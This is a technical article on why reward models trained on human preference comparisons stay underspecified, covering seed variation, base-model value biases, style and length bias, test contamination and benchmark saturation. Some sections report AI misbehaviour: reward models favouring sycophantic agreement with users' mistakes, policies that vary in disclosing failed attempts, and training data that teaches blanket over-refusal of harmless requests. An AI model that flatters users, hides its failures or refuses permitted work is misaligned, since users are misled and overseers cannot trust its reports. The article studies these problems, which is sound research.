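Very large datasets can contain many examples of even rare situations. Role play made up only 0.4% of the 40 million pairs that the Skywork team collected, but that is about 160,000 pairs, many times the size of HelpSteer2. But if the developer already knows which situation matters, writing 17 prompts about it takes far less work than labelling 340,000 random pairs. Random collection is most useful for situations that nobody anticipated.

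A reward model does not take a separate vote on each situation. It generalises from similar cases, so it may handle a rare one well without any examples, or badly with several. Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure of how far a set of comparisons constrains the scores of other responses, which they call connectivity. For two candidate reward models f and g, they calculate

(average squared difference between their score gaps on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt).

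Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. When it is near zero, two reward models can make almost the same predictions on the training pairs but score the test responses very differently. The team proves a limit on the error in the score gaps that is inversely proportional to connectivity. For typical models, the limit is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a dataset with half the connectivity needs about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

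A test of the measure on real data used four simple scoring layers on top of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. All four were tested on UltraFeedback responses labeled by a Skywork reward model.

| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
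| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The Reddit data did better than the two datasets with many safety comparisons, even though its score gaps were the narrowest. Its higher connectivity is a plausible reason, since UltraFeedback consists mostly of general requests. But four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and SafeRLHF did slightly better than Anthropic's data despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

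### Twenty-five reward models from the same comparisons

A direct way to look for underspecification is to train the same model several times and see what changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues introduced the current use of the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They retrained models with different random seeds, which set arbitrary details such as the initial parameters, and tested them for particular behaviours. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with nearly the same held-out performance got different results on these tests.

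D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural fault in the data. Their example of a structural fault is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so the classifier with the best held-out score had to use it, and retraining would have produced the same fault. Annotators who prefer long answers for their own sake create the same kind of fault. With underspecification, a better model fits the data just as well, and chance may decide whether training finds it.

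Eisenstein and colleagues applied the idea to reward models. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. One task used comparisons of Reddit summaries, and another used half of a 44,000-pair set from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A third task, factual consistency, used absolute labels instead of comparisons.

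Accuracy on held-out pairs hardly varied among the 25 models. The team then had each model choose the best of the same 16 responses and counted how often two models made the same choice. Two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, same pretraining seed |
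|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 44.7% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 39.4% | 65.1% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 43.6% | 54.7% |

Models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time on both tasks and at every size. Larger models were more accurate but did not agree much more often. From the smallest size to the largest, agreement between models with different pretraining seeds rose by only 3 percentage points on helpfulness and fell by almost 5 on summaries. Agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell with size on both tasks. Agreement is hard to infer from accuracy, since two models that each rank 69.3%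 of pairs correctly could disagree on as many as 61% of them.

The models also disagree more often when they choose from more candidates. Models with 770 million parameters and different pretraining seeds chose different summaries 22% of the time with two candidates, 61% with 16 and 74% with 64.

Some of these choices were probably between summaries of nearly equal quality, where disagreement does little harm, so the scores are a better guide to how much the disagreement matters. With 64 candidates, the model that made the choice scored its chosen summary an average of 2.12 points above a random one. The average gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.56 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. About three-quarters of the apparent gain was therefore common to all the models. The rest depended on which model made the choice, partly because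 picking the highest of many uncertain scores favours overestimates.

As reinforcement learning trained the summarisation policy, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank its responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Combining reward models with different pretraining seeds reduced errors but did not eliminate those that all the models shared. The experiment used a fixed number of comparisons for each task, so it does not show how many comparisons would have made the models agree.

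Later work supports the main finding, with some qualifications. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring heads on about 50,000 pairs and compared their scores for responses in RewardBench. The variance between heads averaged more than 4, or a typical spread of about 2 points. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially from head to head, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

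All ten heads shared one frozen backbone, so ten separate models might have differed more. But after the first head's initial training, the ten trained together for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may have remained from their random starting values.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values even after identical preference training. Very large datasets do not necessarily remove the base model's influence. After training on the same 26 million Skywork pairs, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B still differed by about 7 percentage points in accuracy on Arena votes.

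Variation can also arise during reinforcement learning. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that repeated training runs reached similar accuracy but produced models that differed in how often they disclosed failed attempts. Fixing the seed and data order did not prevent this, because tiny rounding differences were enough to change the outcome. In another test, the researchers restored a run to its exact state at step 150 and changed only the randomness in the responses sampled afterwards. By step 300, the copies differed widely in how they reported failures. These experiments used policies rather than reward models, but they show that behaviour can diverge late in training, even between runs that were identical until then.

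## Which behaviours do small datasets fail to settle?

A few thousand comparisons can settle some behaviours well and others hardly at all. Preference data can leave a behaviour unsettled in three ways. The data may contain hardly any pairs in which the behaviour decides the label. The behaviour may be confounded with another that nearly always occurs alongside it and explains the label equally well. Or some annotators or datasets may reward what others penalise. More comparisons of the same kind can eventually fix the shortage of relevant pairs, but they reduce confounding only slowly and do not remove the disagreement.

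### From 80,000 pairs to 26 million

Skywork's earlier and later reward models can be compared by category because both generations include a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The main test is *RewardBench 2*, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built mostly from unpublished user prompts. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The last row of the table comes from RM-Bench, which uses pairs of responses, so guessing scores 50%. On its hard split, the worse response has the more polished style.

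| Category | What the better response does | 80K pairs | 26 million pairs | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Answers the question asked, not a similar one | 96.2 | 98.4 | 58% |
| Safety | Declines a request that the others carry out | 93.3 | 96.7 | 51% |
| Factuality | Contains no factual errors | 69.9 | 84.6 | 49% |
| Mathematics | Reaches the correct answer | 62.8 | 77.6 | 40% |
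| Precise instructions | Obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u" | 42.5 | 66.2 | 41% |
| RM-Bench, hard split | Is correct but plainer | 49.3 | 86.5 | 73% |

Safety rose by 3.4 points and factuality by 14.7, but about half of the errors disappeared in both cases. Safety gained fewer points because training on the small dataset had left few safety errors to remove. Many more errors remained in factuality and precise instructions, and accuracy on the hard split was no better than guessing.

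The first five rows use the original 80K model. The RM-Bench figure comes from its second version, trained on about 77,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues report an RM-Bench average of 64.7 for the second version and 71.8 for the first, so a comparison with the first would probably show a smaller gain. The versions differ less on safety, where *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports scores of 90.8 and 92.7 on the original RewardBench.

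Between the generations, the dataset became both larger and much more carefully curated. Adding pairs without that curation had helped little. The base model also matters. Qwen3 8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored only 49.1 on precise instructions and 70.1 on the hard split. The precise-instruction category has only 160 prompts, so the Llama model's gain amounts to 38 more correct choices, and differences of a few points between models mean little.

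Malik and colleagues separated the effect of the data's content from the effect of its size. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on the Skywork pairs, on about 270,000 pairs from the open Tulu 3 project that GPT-4o had labelled, and on the two sets combined. Each row shows the best of several runs.

| Training data | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
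| Skywork, 80K | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Tulu 3, 270K | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

The smaller set did better on safety and focus, but the larger one did 13 points better on factuality. A developer who wants a reward model to detect factual errors may therefore need different comparisons, but not necessarily millions of them. Neither set helped much with precise instructions, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on both scored only 41.9 on these. Ordinary preference data probably contain almost no relevant comparisons, since few users ask for answers without the letter "u". Programs can check many such constraints, so a developer could easily generate suitable pairs.

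Some of the safety score comes from the base model's earlier training. With the combined data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 89.6 on safety, compared with 82.7 for one built on the plain pretrained version. Factuality differed by only 2.3 points.

Ties, the sixth category of RewardBench 2, has prompts with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. The Skywork score rose from 74.1 to 81.2 with the larger dataset, while Qwen3 8B reached only 72.9 with the same pairs. If the comparisons give no reason to prefer one acceptable answer to another, the reward model's preference must come from something other than those comparisons.

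### Values that come from the base model

Christian and colleagues studied this with questions that have no correct answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They gave a reward model the question followed by a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded the score. They repeated this for every token in the vocabulary to rank all the one-token answers. Ranks can be compared between reward models even when their scores are on different scales.

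To interpret the rankings, the team used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". The other covers communion, relationships with other people, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

The team first examined ten leading public reward models, using 54 versions of the question. Those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama models, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were not scoring certain words highly regardless of the question.

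The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. In both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, Llama gives agency words relatively higher probabilities and Gemma gives communion words relatively higher ones. Christian and colleagues also looked for the words that most distinguish the two families. A simple ratio of probabilities is misleading, because it can be enormous for a token that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted the log-ratio by the average probability:

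score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If p is 10⁻¹² and q is 10⁻⁶, the log-ratio is 13.8 but the score is only about 0.000007. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the log-ratio is 1.6 and the score is 0.48. With the smallest model in one family and a 3-billion-parameter model in the other, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

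To find out how much preference data removes the difference, the team trained its own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, well before the models had finished their first pass through the data. The team then drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data had little effect on the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together.

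That figure does not hold for every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama model after training on 106,000 pairs. The gap seemed to widen during training on the Skywork data. Another group trained Llama and Gemma reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and a large gap remained between those too. That group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

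The experiment tested only one-word answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. The trained models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and they were trained with low-rank adaptation, which changes a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the parameters might remove more of the base model's influence. The amount of data needed could also differ for values other than agency and communion.

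A smaller gap between two reward models doesn't show that either has come closer to what people value. Annotators seldom have to choose between freedom and love in the comparisons, so the data provide little evidence about which people value more.

Reward models also favour text from their own base models. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models rank them. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. Differences in the quality of the answers do not explain the result, because all the reward models ranked the same answers.

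### Length and formatting

A preference for polished or familiar style is hard to detect in ordinary comparisons because good answers are often well presented. RM-Bench separates style from substance by pairing a correct response with one that contains a subtle error and varying the style of each. The correct response has the more elaborate style on the easy split, the styles match on the normal split, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style on the hard split.

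| Base model | Preference data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | HelpSteer2 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Skywork, 77K | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Skywork, 77K | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, 77K | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Skywork, 26 million | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork, 26 million | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
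| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, 26 million | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports the Gemma 2 9B result, and Liu and colleagues report the rest. All four models trained on small curated sets scored below 50% on the hard split, where style favours the wrong answer. They had some ability to recognise errors, since they could often identify the correct response when the styles matched, but they scored 25 to 30 points lower on the hard split. The small-data Llama 3.1 8B model also scored slightly lower on the easy split than on the normal one, which a simple preference for polished responses cannot explain.

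A larger base model did not solve the problem. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on HelpSteer2, scored lower on the hard split than a model less than a hundredth of its size trained on the 26 million pairs. Model size did help when the dataset was large, as the two Qwen3 results show. A model that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones has to rely mostly on style, even if its training data favour substance.

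Correct answers are often better presented too, so the labels in a small dataset may not show which quality was preferred. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) suggests that surface features help predict labels. The study trained ten models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and measured how well their scores separated preferred from rejected responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reward models given only the text scored below 0.74. Adding four measurements (length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. Each measurement had little effect by itself, so the improvement seems to come from combinations, such as a refusal that is also short. The models could in principle have learned all of this from the text, but the training comparisons were not enough for them to do so.

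Rewriting responses can separate style from substance. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a language model makes an answer vaguer, then rewrites the vague version to be more specific at about the same length. If a reward model scores the vague version higher, length can't be the reason. Such pairs could also serve as training data.

### Flattery

Agreement with the user is harder to classify than length because it is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged whether a user's claim was valid before counting agreement with it as a fault. A language model graded how far each response endorsed the claim, and its grades matched the majority human label about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed more with the user minus how often it agreed less.

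| User's claim | Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, annotators only weakly favoured agreement, and in all three datasets the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of that preference was for agreeing with valid claims, which is correct. A reward model trained on many such pairs could still learn to score agreement highly whether or not the claim is valid, because the pairs confound agreement with correctness.

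The datasets conflict on invalid moral claims. Arena users strongly favoured the more agreeable response, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one (−2.3 points). The analysis included categories with as few as about 100 pairs, so −2.3 may not differ from zero, but a 26-point difference between datasets is unlikely to be chance. As the consequences of a claim became more serious, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's data.

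Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the annotators' roles partly explain this. An Arena user votes for whichever answer they like, while Community Alignment annotators may think more explicitly about values. Combining the datasets would average these standards without showing which one the developer wants.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's data that reached a stronger conclusion. That analysis found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. The two findings are compatible because one of the best available predictors can still have a small effect.

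Public reward models often favour agreement with a user's mistake. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models scored the endorsing responses higher on average. Because the language model was instructed to agree or disagree, its responses may differ from those a policy would write without those instructions.

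Shapira and colleagues also show that only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it, can shift the scores of agreeing responses relative to correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the average score gap between the two groups equals the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing response across mixed pairs.

This average need not match the majority of judgements. Suppose every agreeing response scores 0, while nine out of ten corrections are clumsy and score −0.4, and the tenth is excellent and scores 3.9. Annotators would prefer the agreeing response about 60% of the time against a clumsy correction, but only 2% of the time against the excellent one. Corrections would score 0.03 higher on average, even though annotators would usually prefer the agreeing response in nine out of ten pairs. A dataset with only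 ten mixed pairs has a 35% chance of containing no excellent correction, and would then teach the reward model to favour agreement.

Who labels the pairs may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who wrote a prompt will be more tolerant of an answer that repeats their own misconception, and that labels from someone else would therefore produce less flattery.

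Removing flattering examples from the data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces some of the behaviour to the choice of language model that writes the responses. The test measured how often a model gave up its correct answer when the user raised one of 11 objections, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly. Preference training could spread this habit even when the training pairs had nothing to do with agreeing with users, so a developer checking the pairs for flattery would find none.

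### Refusals

Comparisons can teach a reward model to favour refusals without teaching it when a refusal is appropriate. If every pair with a refusal comes from a harmful prompt, and the refusal always wins, a reward model that favours any refusal fits the labels as well as one that favours refusals only for harmful prompts. The two models differ only on harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

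Skywork's small dataset avoided this by including harmless prompts for which the compliant answer was preferred. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA similarly paired ordinary answers to safe prompts with refusals generated from a template, and marked the refusals as rejected. Including pairs that favour compliance alongside pairs that favour refusal removes the confounding with little extra work, which helps explain why training on a small dataset can produce good results on safety tests.

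The high safety scores in the Skywork comparison are weaker evidence about over-refusal. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one correct response, which declines, and three incorrect ones, which comply, so a reward model that favoured every refusal would score well. The original RewardBench is a better check because its safety category also includes harmless requests that a model should answer. Both versions of the small-data Skywork model scored above 90 in that category.

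Developers may want a separate safeguard against over-refusal even when their reward model was trained on a large dataset. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used the Llama 3.1 8B Skywork model, trained on 26 million pairs, to reward helpful answers to harmless prompts, but averaged its score with that of a GPT-5-mini judge that discouraged refusals. The judge's prompts include a five-level scale that runs from a direct answer, through a partial refusal that offers a useful alternative, to a response that blocks even safe related requests. Pairs that contrast only full answers with template refusals don't show where the partial refusal should rank.

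### Cultural and minority preferences

Large datasets can still be narrow. Skywork's 40 million pairs are almost all in English, and at most 2.5% are in languages other than English and Chinese, so they contain little evidence of how people judge answers in most languages. Liu and colleagues also estimate that 74% of the pairs involve little controversy and 6% involve a lot.

Translation would not necessarily fill the gap. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns that its method, which adjusts reward models to the preferences of particular countries, may not carry over to judgements in people's native languages, such as Spanish in Chile and Mexico or Hebrew in Israel. Its tests counted a preference as specific to a country if it differed from that of a global reward model. The paper describes this as a convenient measure, not a way to identify authentic cultural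 values. A difference could also come from an annotator's mistake or an error in the global model.

Some researchers are adding small, targeted datasets. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) lists two, with 11,865 and 15,459 examples, both about the size of HelpSteer2. Such datasets can provide evidence about customs missing from general collections, but they cannot resolve disagreements between groups.

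Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A and the other 20%, all from one community, prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits these labels with a score gap of about 1.4 in favour of A. Best-of-N will choose A over B every time, including for users from the community that prefers B. Increasing the dataset from ten thousand comparisons to ten million only makes the estimate of 1.4 more precise. The labels contradict each other when the reward model's input doesn't include whose preference it is predicting, but they could be consistent if it included information about the user or the community.

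Curation can make unsettled behaviours harder to notice. Filtering out disagreement between annotators, as HelpSteer2 did, removes mistakes but may also remove a consistent minority view. The remaining data will look more unanimous than the annotators were.

### Long and multi-turn tasks

There is much less direct evidence on long tasks. Planning makes up only 0.62% of the Skywork pool, which is still about 250,000 pairs. But a request for a travel plan or a study schedule usually needs just one response, so it tests little of what an assistant needs to work through a task over many steps.

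The format of the comparisons is a more basic limitation. In the Skywork data, both responses in a pair follow the same conversation and differ only in the assistant's final turn. An annotator who compares a clarifying question with an immediate answer does not see how the conversation would have continued, so the question may look less helpful even if it would have led to a much better result. Adding more pairs in this format would not supply that missing information.

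Multi-turn conversations can also put pressure on a model that a single prompt does not. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer and asked whether the assistant was sure than when the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. A comparison can cover such a challenge if one response keeps the correct answer and the other abandons it. Annotators would have to compare complete conversations or finished work to learn whether an early decision helped or harmed a longer task.

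## Why can a near-perfect benchmark score mislead?

A reward model can score above 90% on a standard benchmark and still leave many behaviours unspecified. By 2025, the leading models had nearly the same scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, although newer tests showed large differences between them. High scores also did not reliably predict which reward model would train the best policy.

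### How RewardBench filled up

Developers used to test reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators disagreed so often in those datasets that accuracy had a ceiling of 60% to 70%. It therefore uses pairs with a clear reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. A good reward model should be right on every such pair.

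The pairs vary widely in difficulty. Some of the easiest pairs compare an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. In many Chat-Hard pairs, the worse response is well written but answers a slightly different question. In the code pairs, the correct and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens.

Many of the best models scored near the maximum on part of the benchmark from the start. Of the 20 best open models in the original results, 12 scored above 95% on Chat, but none scored above 77% on Chat-Hard. ArmoRM led with 90.8 across the four main categories. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model reached 93.8 in October 2024, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million pairs later reached 96.4. An experimental version, which also learned from flipped pairs, reached 97.8, or roughly 66 errors in 2,985 pairs.

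### Gains that did not carry over

In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer tests. They count seven of these newer tests, but their full results list six.

| Test | What the reward model compares | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Pairs of Chatbot Arena responses | Users' votes |
| PPE Correctness | Up to 32 responses per prompt, from five benchmarks in mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following | Known answers or automatic checks |
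| RMB | Responses to 49 kinds of real-world task | GPT-4 ratings that people then checked |
| RM-Bench | Nearly identical responses in plain or elaborate styles | An error planted in one of them |
| JudgeBench | Pairs of responses to difficult questions | Correctness |
| RewardBench 2 | One good response and three bad ones, in most categories | Programs, language models and people, depending on the category |

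Across all 31 models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with higher scores on other tests. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on the newer tests sometimes improved, fell or stayed the same. The last column below averages the six newer tests. Chance levels differ between the tests, so the averages are useful only for comparing models.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of six newer tests |
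|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B, 26 million pairs | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 63.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B, 77K pairs | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B, 77K pairs | 94.3 | 67.4 |
| QRM, Gemma 2 27B | 94.4 | 60.1 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 96.4 | 84.0 |

FsfairX trails QRM by almost 10 points on RewardBench but leads by 4.5 on the newer tests. Models with similar scores near the top of RewardBench can also differ widely on other tests. QRM and the Skywork Gemma model are the same size and nearly tie on RewardBench, but they differ by about 7 points elsewhere. The two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B are only 3.3 points apart on RewardBench but 19 points apart on the newer tests.

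Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Liu and colleagues concluded that open reward models and preference datasets had made little progress since September 2024. Models with so much in common are likely to make the same mistakes, so their high scores are much weaker evidence of progress than independent results would be.

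### Prompts that appear in both training and test data

Skywork's first dataset overlaps with RewardBench, so its models may have been trained on parts of the test. Liu and colleagues checked for this with a script from the RewardBench team that looks for runs of seven or more words shared by two prompts.

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
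| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 77K, second version | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

More than a fifth of RewardBench's prompts matched something in the first Skywork dataset. Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, whose prompts were written by Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspects this model had seen the test prompts during its own training. If so, test material can enter a dataset without anyone copying it there.

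The same doubt applies to the large public mixtures. Preference 700K matched even more of RewardBench's prompts, about 27%, and several top-ranking models had trained on it or on similar mixtures. But the models Liu and colleagues trained on Preference 700K scored 5 to 6 points lower than those trained on the Skywork data, so matching prompts cannot explain Skywork's lead.

Removing most of the matches did not lower Skywork's scores. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the rest changed almost nothing. A training pair that shares a prompt with the benchmark does not necessarily reveal the answer, because it may contain different responses or reward a different quality. Some matches are also just common phrases. When the team later screened its 40 million pairs for matching runs of 13 words, about 23% of the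 flagged samples were false alarms.

Exact matches therefore seem to have done little to inflate the scores, but a dataset can also resemble a benchmark in its mix of pairs, as Skywork's does. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less closely for other developers' models than for models Malik's team had trained. They see this as a possible sign that the other developers had fitted their models to the first version.

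### How to read a score near the top

A benchmark samples a limited number of pairs, so every score has some random error. For accuracy p on n independent pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 95% on 3,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/3,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.2% to 95.8%. RewardBench's standard error at the same score is slightly larger, about 0.46 points, because its overall score gives the 358 Chat pairs as much weight as the 1,431 Reasoning pairs.

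When two models take the same test, the uncertainty in the gap between their scores depends on how many pairs only one of them gets right. If there are 150 such pairs in a test of 3,000, chance typically produces a gap of about √150 ≈ 12 pairs, or 0.4 percentage points. A lead of less than about twice that, 0.8 points, is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

Six conventional reward models in the 2025 survey scored between 93.8 and 95.1 on RewardBench, and adjacent models in that ranking were at most 0.6 points apart. But their averages on the newer tests ranged from 60.1 to 70.2.

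A larger benchmark has less sampling error, but it can still have a ceiling. Scores can bunch together for several reasons, and each needs a different check.

| Cause | Effect on scores | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | Almost every model gains the same points | Whether small, old models also rank them correctly |
| Wrong labels | A perfect reward model loses points, while one that shares the labeller's mistakes gains them | Whether strong models from different families agree with one another but not with the label |
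| Human disagreement | No single ranking can match every annotator | Whether new annotators also split on the same pairs |
| Shared training data | Related models make the same errors | Whether models with unrelated data make different errors |

If 2% of labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 98%, and one that scores 99% must have matched some of the wrong labels. Correct labels can also allow a shortcut. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solutions are reference answers and the incorrect ones come from a language model. A reward model could score well by telling the two sources apart, without checking the mathematics.

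Benchmark scores can plateau below the benchmark's ceiling. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 language models and reward models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on PPE Preference. All of them scored between 60% and 70%. But a Skywork model had already reached 77.3%, and its experimental version 79.8%. The ceiling must therefore be at least 79.8%, so disagreement among Arena users doesn't fully explain the plateau. Some of Skywork's lead, though, may come from learning those users' habits.

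### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Even without these problems, a high score is useful to a developer only if it predicts a good policy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link in a simulation. They trained ten reward models on the same base, each with a different share of the training labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated

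(gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy) / (gain in gold reward from optimising the gold reward directly).

A result of 1 means using the proxy did not reduce performance, and a negative result means training made the policy worse. The correlation between the proxies' ranking by RewardBench accuracy and their ranking by policy results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Accuracy was useful on average, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies.

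The most informative test pairs also depended on the method. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results better when the preferred response was of middling quality and the rejected one was worse. For PPO, pairs of excellent and middling responses were more informative, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. A benchmark of obvious contrasts would not test the distinctions that matter most late in training.

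These reward models differed only in how many random label errors they had learned from. Reward models used in practice also differ in base model, training data and systematic biases, so the relationship could easily be weaker for them.

Malik and colleagues tested a wider range of reward models when they built RewardBench 2. In their best-of-N test, each of 113 reward models chose one of 16 responses that the same policy had generated for each prompt. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result across the seven benchmarks was 0.87.

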